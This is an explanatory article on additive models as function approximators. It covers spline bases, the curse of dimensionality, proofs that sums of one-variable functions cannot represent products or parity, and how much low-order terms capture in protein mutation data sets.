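# Additive models as universal approximators: what sums of low-dimensional functions can and cannot represent

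## Additive models, universal approximation and the curse of dimensionality

An additive model is a function of several inputs that takes the form of a sum, where each term depends on only one or a few of the inputs. In the simplest version every term has a single input:

f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here d is the number of inputs, c is a constant and the f_j are the component functions. A component function can have any shape, so it may rise, level off and fall again. Linear regression is the special case where every f_j is a straight line. Statisticians use additive models to predict an outcome from a table of measurements. Much of the appeal is that a person can plot each f_j as a curve and see how the prediction depends on that input. Plotted component functions are also called shape functions.

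An additive model can predict how many bicycles people hire in a city in a given hour by adding the effects of temperature, time of day and rain to an average. Suppose the average is 200, a temperature of 22 degrees adds 80, the five o'clock rush adds 150 and rain subtracts 90. The model predicts 200 + 80 + 150 − 90 = 340 hires. The effect of temperature can follow a curve, since warmth brings cyclists out and strong heat keeps them at home, but it cannot depend on the hour. So 22 degrees adds 80 hires both at five in the afternoon and at three in the morning, when few people want a bicycle in any weather.

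What the model lacks is an interaction, meaning a part of the function that depends on several inputs jointly and does not split into functions of fewer of them. The direct repair is a term that takes both temperature and hour. The order of an additive model is the largest number of inputs that any single component function may depend on, so the formula above has order 1, and a model of order 2 looks like this:

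f(x) = c + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{j<k} f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Sometimes a cheaper repair works. A link function g is a one-variable function that relates the sum to the predicted quantity μ:

g(μ) = c + Σ_j f_j(x_j)

If g is the logarithm, effects that add on the right-hand side multiply μ on the left. Warm weather might then raise bicycle hires by 40 percent at every hour, which adds many hires at rush hour and almost none at night. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, points out that a link also keeps predictions in a sensible range, such as above zero for a count or between 0 and 1 for a probability. For probabilities the usual choice is the log-odds, g(p) = log(p/(1−p)), whose inverse is the logistic function.

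In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) combined a sum of functions with a link function. They replaced the linear part of regression models such as logistic regression, Σ β_j X_j, with a sum of smooth functions, Σ s_j(X_j), and estimated the functions' shapes from the data without choosing a formula in advance.

### Building a curve from B-splines

A computer must store a curve as a finite list of numbers. The standard approach is to fix K known functions b_1, …, b_K and write each component function as β_1 b_1(x) + … + β_K b_K(x). Fitting a component function then means finding its K coefficients. B-splines are a popular choice for the b_k.

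The handbook chapter *Spline Basics* (2001) constructs B-splines using a row of points, called knots, along the range of the input. It starts with boxes, functions equal to 1 between two neighbouring knots and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying one box by a rising ramp and the next by a falling ramp, then adding the products, gives a tent-shaped function. The same step turns two neighbouring tents into a smooth hump of three parabola pieces. One more round gives the cubic B-spline, a bump of four cubic pieces that is positive across four neighbouring knot intervals and zero elsewhere.

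Since each bump spans four intervals, at most four bumps are nonzero at any point. Their heights add up to 1, so the value of the curve is a weighted average of four nearby coefficients. With evenly spaced knots, the weights halfway between two knots are 1/48, 23/48, 23/48 and 1/48. Changing one coefficient changes the curve only over four intervals. The curve's slope and second derivative are continuous at the knots.

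How good is the fit? Sande, Manni and Speleers (2018), in *Sharp error estimates for spline approximation*, proved a bound with an explicit constant. Let h be the widest gap between neighbouring knots and let u be the target curve. The best cubic spline misses u by at most

(h/π)^r × (size of the r-th derivative of u)

for any r up to 4 for which that derivative exists and has a finite size. Both the miss and the size here are root-mean-square averages over the interval. With r = 4, halving the knot spacing cuts the bound by a factor of 16.

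Ten coefficients can closely approximate a smooth curve in one variable. For one full sine wave on the interval from 0 to 1, the fourth derivative is (2π)^4 times the wave, so the error bound is (2h)^4 times the wave's amplitude. Ten cubic B-splines cover seven equal intervals, so h is 1/7 and the error is at most 0.67 percent of the amplitude. Seventeen cover fourteen intervals and reduce the bound to 0.04 percent. For a curve with a sharp corner, the theorem applies only with r = 1, so halving the spacing only halves the bound.

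Terms with two inputs use the same bumps. Wood starts with a curve in one input, Σ_j α_j a_j(z), and lets every coefficient α_j vary smoothly with a second input x. Writing each α_j as its own sum of bumps in x gives

f(x, z) = Σ_j Σ_k β_jk a_j(z) b_k(x)

so ten bumps per input turn into 100 coefficients for the pair. Three inputs take 1,000. This remains the current way of doing it, as in *Structured Secant Methods to Select Smoothing Parameters for General Smooth Models* (2026), where smooth terms in several inputs again come from products of one-variable bases.

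### Universal approximation

A family of functions is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function f on a bounded closed region and every tolerance ε > 0, the family contains some g with |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every point x of the region. Equivalently, the family is dense in the continuous functions under the uniform norm. This norm measures the largest error anywhere in the region, so a small average error is not enough.

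The definition concerns a family whose members can grow without limit, so no single network or spline of fixed size is universal. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, separate density, which guarantees only that a good enough approximation exists, from rates, which give the size it needs. In one dimension, they get both from a staircase. If f never changes faster than C units per unit of x, a staircase with C/ε equal steps (rounded up) on the interval from 0 to 1 stays within ε of f. For example, 200 steps are enough to approximate a curve with slope at most 2 to within 0.01.

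In more than one dimension, many proofs use the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. By this theorem, a family of continuous functions on a closed, bounded region can uniformly approximate every continuous function on that region to any accuracy if it meets three conditions: it contains the constant functions; it contains all sums, products and constant multiples of its members; and for any two different points, it contains a function that takes different values at them. Polynomials in several variables meet all three conditions.

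Sums of one-variable functions meet all of the theorem's conditions except closure under multiplication. For example, x_1 and x_2 are both one-variable functions, but their product is not a sum of one-variable functions. Failing this condition does not by itself rule out universality, but one-variable sums are in fact not universal, while sums nested inside further one-variable functions can be. An additive model of order d is trivially universal because a single term can take all d inputs. The orders in between are more interesting, and low orders are desirable because they require fewer resources.

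### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a model has 20 inputs and uses 10 basis functions for each.

| Component functions | Number of terms | Coefficients per term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input each | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All pairs | 190 | 100 | 19,000 |
| All triples | 1,140 | 1,000 | 1,140,000 |
| One term in all 20 inputs (full grid) | 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 |

At eight bytes per coefficient, the full grid would fill 800 million one-terabyte disks. The table double-counts a little, because a pair term can also reproduce any function of either input alone. Without the duplicates, a model with all one-variable and pair terms has 1 + 20·9 + 190·81 = 15,571 free coefficients. Including every order up to 20 gives (1 + 9)^20, which is the full grid again. The choice of order can therefore take the model from a couple of hundred coefficients to far too many to store. For a fixed order m,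 the count grows like d^m in the number of inputs d, and the exponential growth comes only from raising m.

That growth is the curse of dimensionality for parameters, in which the number needed for a given accuracy rises exponentially with the number of inputs. In general, more efficient schemes than a full grid do not avoid it. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) considers all functions of n inputs with m continuous derivatives of bounded size. A neural network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate every such function within ε, and the paper cites results showing that no reasonable method improves on that exponent. For m = 4, halving ε multiplies the number of units by about 1.2 with one input, by 32 with 20 inputs and by some 34 million with 100. Greater smoothness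 (a larger m) reduces the size of the exponent, but for any fixed m it still grows in proportion to n.

The bound holds when only the target's smoothness is known. Knowing more about the target can make a better approximation possible. An additive model assumes that the target also has no important interactions above some order.

The number of data points needed for a given accuracy also rises exponentially with the number of inputs. This curse of dimensionality for samples is a separate problem, which more computer memory cannot solve. Dividing the range of each of the 20 inputs into ten equal parts gives 10^20 cells, and a data set with a million rows leaves practically all of them empty. An order-1 model uses the same rows far better, because every row provides information about all 20 curves. If the data are spread evenly, each tenth of an input's range contains 100,000 rows, each cell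 of a pair term contains 10,000, and each cell of a triple term contains 1,000.

In practice, one of these two curses can matter more than the other. An engineer who wants a compact replacement for a slow simulator can generate as many samples as the budget allows, and may care mostly about the number of parameters. A doctor with records of a few hundred patients can use a model with many parameters but has too few samples.

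### Approximation error and estimation error

The gap between a fitted model and the truth has two parts. Approximation error is the distance from the true function to the best function the form can express, even with unlimited perfect data. Estimation error is what finite, noisy data add, because the fitting procedure lands on some other member of the family. If f is the truth, f* the best member and f̂ the fitted one, then

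‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ‖f − f*‖ + ‖f* − f̂‖

with the approximation error first on the right and the estimation error second.

For a single curve, Wood balances approximation error against sampling error. With K evenly spaced cubic basis functions, the approximation error falls like K^(−4), while the sampling error from n data points is at worst about √(K/n). Setting the two equal gives K^9 = n, or K = n^(1/9), so doubling the number of basis functions is worthwhile only with 512 times as much data. Software usually uses a few more basis functions than this and adds a penalty on wiggliness, which is the integral of the squared second derivative times a constant λ chosen partly from the data. (A more careful analysis with the penalty suggests K of order n^(1/5).) Because of the penalty, the number of coefficients overstates how much data a model needs. For example, Wood fits a curve to global annual temperatures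 with 50 basis functions, but the penalized curve has only 11.7 effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of coefficients that can vary freely.

The approximation error of an additive model has two sources. The first is the limited number of basis functions, and finer knots drive this error towards zero. The second is any interaction above the model's order, and neither finer knots nor more data reduce the error it causes. Raising the order does reduce it, but adds many coefficients and so increases the estimation error for the same data.

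### Reach, cost and readability

Anyone considering an additive model faces three questions: which functions it can represent or approximate, how many parameters and samples it needs, and whether a person can understand its predictions by looking at the component functions.

In an example from Wood, the outcome is whether a person with diabetes has retinopathy (damage to the retina). The model sets the log-odds equal to a sum of three curves, for disease duration, the percentage of glycosylated haemoglobin (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and body mass index, plus a surface for each pair of these inputs. It therefore cannot represent an interaction among all three inputs. The fitted curves have 3.34 effective degrees of freedom for duration, 2.26 for body mass index and 0.99 for haemoglobin, whose curve is close to a straight line. The fitting procedure shrank two of the surfaces to zero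 and kept only the one for haemoglobin and body mass index, with 1.7 effective degrees of freedom, so a doctor can read the whole model from three curves and one surface.

Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged, so the height of a single curve is meaningless without a convention to fix it. The usual convention makes each curve sum to zero over the data. Pair surfaces need a similar constraint, or they can absorb part of the one-variable curves. The model also becomes harder to read as the order of its terms rises, even when the number of parameters is manageable. With 20 inputs, the 20 curves fit on a page, but the 190 pair surfaces take many pages, and a function of three inputs has no ordinary plot.

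## The product of two variables: what a sum of one-variable functions cannot represent

The product f(x, y) = xy is about the simplest function with an interaction. Let both inputs run from 0 to 1, and let a(x, y) = c + g(x) + h(y) be any additive model of order 1. At the four corners of the square its values satisfy

a(0,0) − a(1,0) − a(0,1) + a(1,1) = 0

because c, g(0), g(1), h(0) and h(1) each appear as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign. The same combination of the product's values is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The four errors xy − a(x, y), combined with the same signs, therefore also give 1, and four numbers cannot do that if all of them are smaller than 1/4 in size. So every order-1 model misses xy by at least 1/4 at one of the corners.

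The model x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 achieves exactly this accuracy. Its error is xy − x/2 − y/2 + 1/4 = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), and each factor is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the error is at most 1/4 in absolute value.

| Corner | xy | x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |

The argument uses nothing about the shapes of g and h, so the floor of 1/4 holds for any number of B-splines and any amount of data. Jumps in the curves do not help either. Diliberto and Straus (1951), in *On the approximation of a function of several variables*, proved that discontinuous component functions never beat continuous ones when the target is continuous. One-variable sums are therefore not universal approximators once there are two inputs, a limitation that van Deventer, Janse van Rensburg and Bosman (2022),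 in *KASAM*, acknowledge for their own sum of cubic B-spline functions. (Other forms have no trouble with xy. It is a difference of two squares of linear combinations, and for positive inputs a logarithmic link turns it into a sum.)

### Average error and the choice of domain

An error of 1/4 is large for a function that only ranges from 0 to 1, but the average error is much smaller. Write x = 1/2 + u and y = 1/2 + v, so that

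xy = 1/4 + u/2 + v/2 + uv

If x and y are independent and uniform, u and v each have mean 0 and variance 1/12. The three varying terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(xy) = 1/48 + 1/48 + 1/144 = 7/144

The additive part, u/2 + v/2, contributes 6/144 to the total variance of 7/144. No additive model can explain more, because uv averages to zero along every vertical and horizontal line and is therefore uncorrelated with any function of x alone or y alone. The best additive model explains 6/7 of the variance, or 86 percent, with a root-mean-square error of 1/12, so xy looks nearly additive by this measure. Functional ANOVA splits the variance of any function in the same way.

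If the inputs instead run from −1 to 1, both means are zero, the terms in u and v alone disappear, and the interaction accounts for the whole variance of 1/9. The additive share drops from 86 percent to zero. The smallest possible worst error also rises. The corner values of xy are now 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the signed sum is 4 and the worst error of any additive model is at least 1. A model that predicts 0 everywhere achieves this bound.

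For independent inputs with the same mean μ and variance σ², the additive share of xy is

2μ² / (2μ² + σ²)

so it depends on how far the inputs lie from zero compared with how much they vary. On the square from 10 to 11 the share is 99.96 percent. The worst-case floor behaves differently. On a rectangle with sides p and q it is pq/4, wherever the rectangle lies. The square from 10 to 11 therefore has the same floor of 1/4 as the unit square, although 1/4 matters much less when the product ranges from 100 to 121.

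The additive share depends on how the inputs are distributed, even when they cover the same region. Suppose two drugs are harmless alone but cause harm together, and each patient takes each drug with probability p, independently. Harm is then the product of two inputs that equal 0 or 1, and the additive share is 2p/(1 + p). An additive model captures 95 percent of the variance if 90 percent of patients take each drug, but only 2 percent if 1 percent do. The biology is identical in both populations, so a high additive share in one data set is weak evidence that an additive model will fit another well.

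### Exclusive-or and parity

When x and y are each −1 or 1, with −1 standing for true and 1 for false, the product xy is the logical function exclusive-or, since it is −1 when exactly one input is true and 1 otherwise. With more inputs, the product gives parity, which is −1 when an odd number of inputs are true and 1 when an even number are.

Parity, the product P of all k coordinates on {−1, 1}^k, cannot be written as a sum of functions that each depend on fewer than k coordinates. Let g be any function that ignores at least one coordinate, say the j-th. If two points differ only in coordinate j, g has the same value at both and P has opposite signs, so P·g sums to zero over the two points. All 2^k points split into such pairs, so P·g also sums to zero over the whole set. P is therefore orthogonal to every function of fewer than k coordinates, and to every sum of such functions.

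Since P² = 1 everywhere, the average of P(P − s) is 1. P is never larger than 1 in size, so the average of |P − s| is at least 1, and so is the largest error. The constant 0 has error exactly 1. For 20 inputs, then, a model with all possible terms in up to 19 inputs can do no better on parity than one with no terms. It also captures none of the variance when all points are equally likely. Among functions with values between −1 and 1, parity is the worst case for a sum of limited order, because the constant 0 has error at most 1 on any such function.

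The error also depends heavily on the domain. On the unit cube [0, 1]^k, the best approximation to x_1x_2…x_k by a sum of functions of at most k − 1 inputs each leaves the error (x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2)…(x_k − 1/2), which never exceeds 2^(−k) in absolute value. With ten inputs that bound is less than 0.001, and for uniform inputs the missing tenth-order interaction accounts for about a millionth of the variance. On [−1, 1]^10, any such approximation to the same product has a maximum error of at least 1, and the missing interaction accounts for all of the variance.

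An additive model still cannot represent exclusive-or when combined with one of the usual link functions. Suppose a model applies an increasing function, such as the logistic, to g(x) + h(y), and gets the sign of xy right at all four points of {−1, 1}². At y = 1 the prediction must be higher for x = 1 than for x = −1, so g(1) > g(−1). At y = −1 it must be lower, so g(1) < g(−1). These inequalities contradict each other, so an additive logistic regression misclassifies at least one of the four points, however flexible its curves are. An outer function that falls and then rises can work, since xy is 1 when x + y is 2 or −2, and −1 when x + y is 0.

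### Closed paths: the general test for two variables

The corner calculation gives the exact error for many functions besides xy. Aliev, Guliyev and Jabiyev (2025), in *Best approximation of a three-variable function by sum of one-variable coordinate functions*, attribute the following formula to Rivlin and Sibner. If the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is never negative on the unit square, the smallest possible worst-case error is

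E(f) = ¼ [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]

For e^(xy), for example, the floor is (e − 1)/4, or about 0.43.

Ismailov (2020), in *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks*, gives a short proof that also produces a best model. The horizontal and vertical lines through any point (x, y) divide the square into four rectangles. For each rectangle, the proof uses a quarter of the signed corner sum of f. The condition on the derivative makes these four numbers nonnegative, and they add up to E(f). Adding the numbers for the lower-left and upper-right rectangles and subtracting the other two gives a function that differs from f only by an additive function, so it is the error of some additive model. Its absolute value never exceeds E(f), and it equals ±E(f) at the corners, with alternating signs. For f(x, y) = xy, the four numbers are the rectangles' areas divided by 4, and their signed combination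 is zero at the centre of the square.

The formula can fail when the mixed derivative changes sign. The function sin(2πx)·sin(2πy) is zero at all four corners of the square. But it alternates between 1 and −1 at the corners of the smaller square where x and y are each 1/4 or 3/4, so no sum of a function of x and a function of y can approximate it with a maximum error below 1.

In general one has to look beyond rectangles. The RAND Corporation had asked for a way to compute the floor for an arbitrary continuous function, with the small computer memories of the day in mind: a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a million entries, whereas two one-variable lists take 2,000. Diliberto and Straus answered with closed paths. A closed path is a sequence of points p_1, …, p_2n in which neighbours share a coordinate, alternately x and y, and the last point connects back to the first. Ismailov credits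 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold with a better name, "bolt of lightning". To each path belongs an alternating average:

(1/2n) [f(p_1) − f(p_2) + f(p_3) − … − f(p_2n)]

This average is zero for an additive function, since every value of g and of h enters once with each sign. For any other function, the average's absolute value is a lower bound on the error, by the same reasoning as at the corners of the square. Diliberto and Straus proved that, for every continuous function on the square, the smallest possible error equals the supremum of these lower bounds over all closed paths. Rectangles are enough to decide whether a function is exactly additive, but longer paths may be needed to measure how far it is from additive.

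They also gave a procedure that approaches the smallest possible error. It subtracts the midpoint between the function's highest and lowest values on each vertical line, does the same to the remainder on each horizontal line, and repeats. For xy on the unit square, the vertical step subtracts x/2 and leaves x(y − 1/2). The horizontal step then subtracts (y − 1/2)/2 and leaves (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), so two steps are enough to reach the minimum.

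Diliberto and Straus thought that all of this carried over to three or more variables. It does not. As Aliev and colleagues recount, Aumann found the generalisation to be incorrect and Medvedev later constructed a direct counterexample. What replaces closed paths is a set of weighted points whose weights add up to zero on every plane where one coordinate is fixed. The floor is then the largest value of

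|Σ λ_i f(p_i)| / Σ |λ_i|

over all such sets, a formula that goes back to Golomb and that Ismailov later proved in a stronger form.

For the function xyz on the unit cube, unequal weights give a better lower bound on the error than patterns of four equally weighted points, which give only 1/4. The weights are 2 at (1,1,1), −1 at each of (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and 1 at (0,0,0). They sum to zero on the plane x = 1 (2 − 1 − 1) and on x = 0 (−1 + 1), and the same holds for y and z, so the weighted sum of any additive model is zero. The weighted sum of xyz is 2 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 6, so every additive model has a maximum error of at least 2/6 = 1/3. The model (x + y + z − 1)/3 attains this bound.

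No explicit formula is known for the general three-variable case. Aliev and colleagues proved that if the function has nonnegative mixed differences in every pair of inputs, a finite set of candidate points is enough. This set depends on the function, whereas with two variables the four corners of the square always suffice.

### Thin sets and data on a curve

These lower bounds on the error all depend on which points the region contains. Any region with an interior contains a small rectangle, so sums of one-variable functions cannot approximate every continuous function on it well. A thin set, however, may contain no closed path. On the graph of an increasing function, no two points share an x or a y, so no path can connect them. Every function on such a curve is a function of x alone; for example, xy equals x³ on the curve y = x² with x ≥ 0.

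A less obvious example is a pair of parallel line segments with positive slope. The pair contains different points with the same x, so a function on it need not depend on x alone. Still, a path that jumps between the segments climbs like a staircase and never returns to its start, and Ismailov shows that one-variable sums represent every continuous function there. The two diagonals of the unit square are also two line segments, but they contain all four corners, so any such sum has a maximum error of at least 1/4 in approximating xy on them, as on the whole square.

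Marshall and O'Farrell (1979), in *Uniform approximation by real functions*, studied when sums of one-variable functions can approximate every continuous function. In the version Ismailov gives for two variables, they can do so on a closed, bounded set exactly when it contains no closed path, provided that the points reachable by paths from any given start form a closed set. Exact representation with continuous component functions also requires a limit on the length of paths in the set. Checking for rectangles is no longer enough on such sets. The six points (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1) contain no rectangle, but in that order they form a closed path. If a function alternates between 1 and −1 along this path, any sum of one-variable functions differs from it by at least 1 at one or more of the points.

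If no value of x occurs twice in a data set, the data contain no closed path, and a sufficiently wiggly g(x) can fit every row exactly, whatever the true function is. A perfect fit to the training data therefore does not show that the target lacks interactions. The error floor appears in predictions for new points, and penalizing wiggliness makes it appear in the training error too.

Strongly related inputs can hide an interaction even without any wiggly curves. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1 and never differ by more than δ. Since

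xy = (x² + y²)/2 − (x − y)²/2

the additive model (x² + y²)/2 − δ²/4 is never off by more than δ²/4. That is also the floor, because the band contains squares of side δ. With δ = 0.1 the worst error is 0.0025, a hundredth of its value on the full square, and even slight measurement noise would cover it.

Such a model is accurate only near the diagonal. If x and y are always equal in the data, then x², y² and (x² + y²)/2 all fit the product perfectly, but at the point (1, 0), where the true value is 0, they predict 1, 0 and 1/2. Their plotted curves also differ. The whole effect comes from x in the first model and from y in the second, and no amount of data from the diagonal can distinguish between the models.

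## Protein and gene data: how much low-order terms capture

When the inputs are independent, any function with a finite variance splits into uncorrelated parts, as xy did. Statisticians call this split the functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. It begins with the mean, f_0 = E[f]. To get the effect of one input, average f over all the other inputs and subtract the mean:

f_i(x_i) = E[f | x_i] − f_0

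For a pair term, average over all inputs except those two, then subtract the mean and the two single effects:

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[f | x_i, x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f_0

Triples follow the same recipe, and the term in all d inputs makes the sum exact.

Suppose a protein works only if it carries two particular mutations, and its score is 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. One of the four variants works, so the mean is 1/4. Half of the variants with the first mutation work, so having that mutation adds 1/4 and lacking it subtracts 1/4. The second mutation has the same effects. For the double mutant, the mean and the two single effects sum to 3/4, and the pair term is the remaining 1/4.

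Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Of two different terms, at least one has an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add:

Var(f) = Σ_i Var(f_i) + Σ_{i<j} Var(f_ij) + …

In the protein example, each of the three terms has variance 1/16, so the additive part accounts for 2/3 of the total variance. Wassily Hoeffding used this decomposition in 1948. The variance shares are now named after Ilya Sobol', who made them a standard measure of how much each input matters. Hegland and Pestov (1999), in *Additive Models in High Dimensions*, proved that truncating the decomposition at order m gives the additive model of that order with the smallest mean squared error, so no other model of order m can explain a larger share of the variance.

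The effective dimension of a function is the smallest order at which the share reaches a chosen level, usually 99 percent. The function xy has effective dimension 2 on the unit square and 1 on the square from 10 to 11. The idea comes from finance, where analysts in the 1990s valued mortgage-backed securities with integrals over 360 inputs, one for each month of a thirty-year loan. One numerical method worked surprisingly well, even though its error bounds seemed useless for so many inputs. Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen explained this in 1997 by showing that nearly all the variance of such an integrand can lie in terms that each depend on a single input.

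The recipe can produce spurious interactions when inputs are correlated. Take f = x + y, where x and y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Averaging f over y at a fixed x gives (1 + ρ)x, because the mean of y depends on x. The effect of y is likewise (1 + ρ)y. To make the sum exact, the recipe has to add a pair term of −ρ(x + y), even though f has no interaction. In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed fitting all terms jointly and requiring each one to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs. For f, this recovers the single effects x and y. They are still correlated with each other, so the variance of f is not the sum of their variances.

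### When interactions fade as inputs are added

Hegland and Pestov asked when the dropped terms become negligible as the number of inputs n grows. Let the inputs be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For each set of m different inputs, differentiate f once with respect to each of them, square the result, and add up the squares over all such sets. Suppose this total never exceeds L_m²/n^m, where the constant L_m is the same for every n. Then a sum that keeps all terms in up to m − 1 inputs has a mean squared error of at most

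L_m² / (3n)^m

The error of a constant is thus of order 1/n, that of one-input terms 1/n², and that of pairs 1/n³.

This is a demanding condition. For m = 1 it limits the typical slope in each input to L_1/n, as in an average of n measurements, so no input matters much by itself. Such a function is nearly constant when n is large, which makes a small error easy to achieve. The additive terms' share of the variance is a fairer test. For one of the paper's examples, exp(−(x_1² + … + x_n²)/n), interactions make up about 0.4 percent of the variance with 10 inputs and 0.04 percent with 100, so the additive share approaches 1. The condition on mixed derivatives rules out the product of all n inputs, which lower-order terms do not help approximate.

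Hegland and Pestov also allow some dependence between inputs. The error bound is then multiplied by the largest ratio of the actual probability density to the density that independent inputs would have. That ratio goes to infinity as one input becomes a copy of another.

The theorem suits functions of many similar parts, such as the employees of a company or the stars of a galaxy (the paper's examples). But in a protein, a few positions can matter more than all the others together, so one has to measure how much the low-order terms capture.

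### Twenty protein data sets

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. If each position, or site, is an input, a one-site component function is a list of at most 20 numbers, so it needs no splines. Laboratories can choose which combinations of mutations to make, which avoids the problem of correlated inputs. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and many expected a lot of it. In 2020, *Minimum epistasis interpolation for sequence-function relationships* cited "abundant evidence" that pair terms were not sufficient.

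Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, came to the opposite view after reanalysing 20 data sets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other proteins. The experiments varied between 3 and 16 sites, with 2 to 20 amino acids at each. That gives between 32 and 160,000 possible variants per data set, of which the laboratories had measured at least 40 percent. The model is a functional ANOVA that weights all variants equally, with a link function around it:

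s = e_0 + Σ_i e_i(g_i) + Σ_{i<j} e_ij(g_i, g_j)

y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s))

Here g_i is the amino acid at site i, s is a score and y is the measured property, such as binding strength or brightness. The fit estimates the effects and the lower and upper limits L and U, and a penalty shrinks small effects to zero. Park and colleagues then predicted y for variants left out of the fit. The table gives the median R² (the fraction of variance predicted) over the 20 data sets.

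| Terms included | R² with the link | R² without the link |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Up to two sites | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Up to three sites | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With pair terms and the link, every data set reached at least 0.92, whereas four stayed at or below about 0.75 with one-site terms alone. In green fluorescent protein, pair terms account for 38 percent of the variance, and most of the important ones involve five sites packed around the part that emits light.

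Only 6 to 44 of the possible terms are needed for an R² of 0.9 in every data set except one, for which the experimenters had picked sites known to interact. That is few enough for a biologist to read through. Finding the right terms takes data on many more variants than there are terms. For one antibody (data set CR9114-B), ten one-site effects explain 90 percent of the variance, but Park and colleagues needed about 16,000 of the 65,536 variants to identify them, because 99.9 percent of the variants showed no detectable binding and so carried almost no information about the effects. In another antibody data set of the same size, where nearly all variants fell within the measurable range, 99 random variants were enough.

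### Interactions that come from the measurement scale

Protein folding shows why the link makes the biggest difference in the first row of the table. Protein molecules switch between a folded and an unfolded state, and the fraction folded is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures stability in units of energy. Suppose the original protein has s = 4 and each of three mutations lowers s by 3, so the effects add exactly on the energy scale.

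| Mutations | s | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | −5 | 0.7% |

A researcher who works with the percentages sees that each mutation lowers the folded share by 25 points, and so expects 48 percent for a double mutant. The measured 12 percent looks like a harmful interaction of 36 points. Applying the single effects and these pair interactions to the triple mutant predicts that −85 percent of the molecules fold, so the researcher must add a three-way interaction of +86 points. All of these interactions come from the curve between energy and folding. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) makes the broader point that a nonlinear function of an additive trait can expand into an infinite series of higher-order terms. No link removes interactions in the trait itself, as the exclusive-or example showed for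 increasing links.

Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, tested this idea on variants far from the original sequence. They chose 34 mutations in GRB2-SH3, a small protein domain, and measured the amount of folded protein in cells for 129,320 of the 2^34 (about 17 billion) possible combinations. An earlier experiment with only single and double mutants had given an energy for each mutation. Adding up these energies and applying the folding curve predicted half of the variance in the new data, even though 94 percent of the test variants carried at least 13 mutations. A linear model trained on the same earlier data predicted 32 percent.

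Refitted to the new data, the additive energy model reached an R² of 0.63. The linear model reached 0.62, so the link hardly improved the fit, although the linear model's errors followed a systematic pattern. Adding 561 pair terms to the energy model raised its R² to 0.72. The link mattered more in a library with all combinations of 15 mutations. There the energy model reached an R² of 0.93 with 16 parameters. The linear model reached 0.87 and could match the energy model only with pair and triple terms, which brought it to hundreds of parameters. Faure and colleagues call such superfluous terms "phantom epistasis", a name from earlier work.

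The choice of mutations favours the additive model somewhat. Over 99.9 percent of variants with ten random mutations would not fold, so Faure and colleagues used an additive model to select mutations that should leave the protein intact in combination. The test therefore includes few mutations that wreck the protein. An R² of 0.72 also leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, and measurement noise is probably too small to account for all of it, since repeated measurements correlated at more than 0.91. The fit was better with 15 mutations than with 34, which Faure and colleagues take as a hint that higher-order interactions become more important as sequences diverge.

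### What a high variance share can hide

In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) objected to an early version of the work by Park and colleagues. Their own laboratories had produced several of the 20 data sets. They agreed that low-order terms explain almost all the variance in some of these data sets, but disputed what follows from it.

How much of an effect counts as additive depends on the starting point. In the protein that works only with two mutations, averaging over all variants makes 2/3 of the variance additive. Relative to the original protein, neither mutation does anything alone, so the whole effect is an interaction. Dupic and colleagues show that, for two options per site and an ordinary least-squares fit, the two descriptions make identical predictions at every order, and a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the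 other. The choice still matters for interpretation because evolution starts from an actual protein and usually changes one site at a time. A benefit that requires two mutations, neither useful alone, is therefore hard to reach, and the 2/3 figure does not reflect this difficulty.

Terms can also be large and real and still add little to R². In data on the antibody CR9114, Dupic and colleagues found coefficients as large as 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005, for combinations of five mutations. If a model explains 96 percent of the variance, as many as 1 percent of the variants can still be off by two standard deviations. Park and colleagues counted the variants that the pair model missed by more than a fifth of the measured range, and found none in six data sets and between 0.02 and 2 percent in the others. Some of these misses may be noise, but 2 percent of 160,000 variants is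 3,200 proteins, which may matter to an engineer looking for an unusually good one.

The link function is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. In the antibody data where 99.9 percent of variants have no detectable binding, the link function raises the R² of one-site terms from 0.01 to 0.97. Park and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of the measurement. Dupic and colleagues think such data often reflect strong high-order epistasis, because binding may require several contacts at once.

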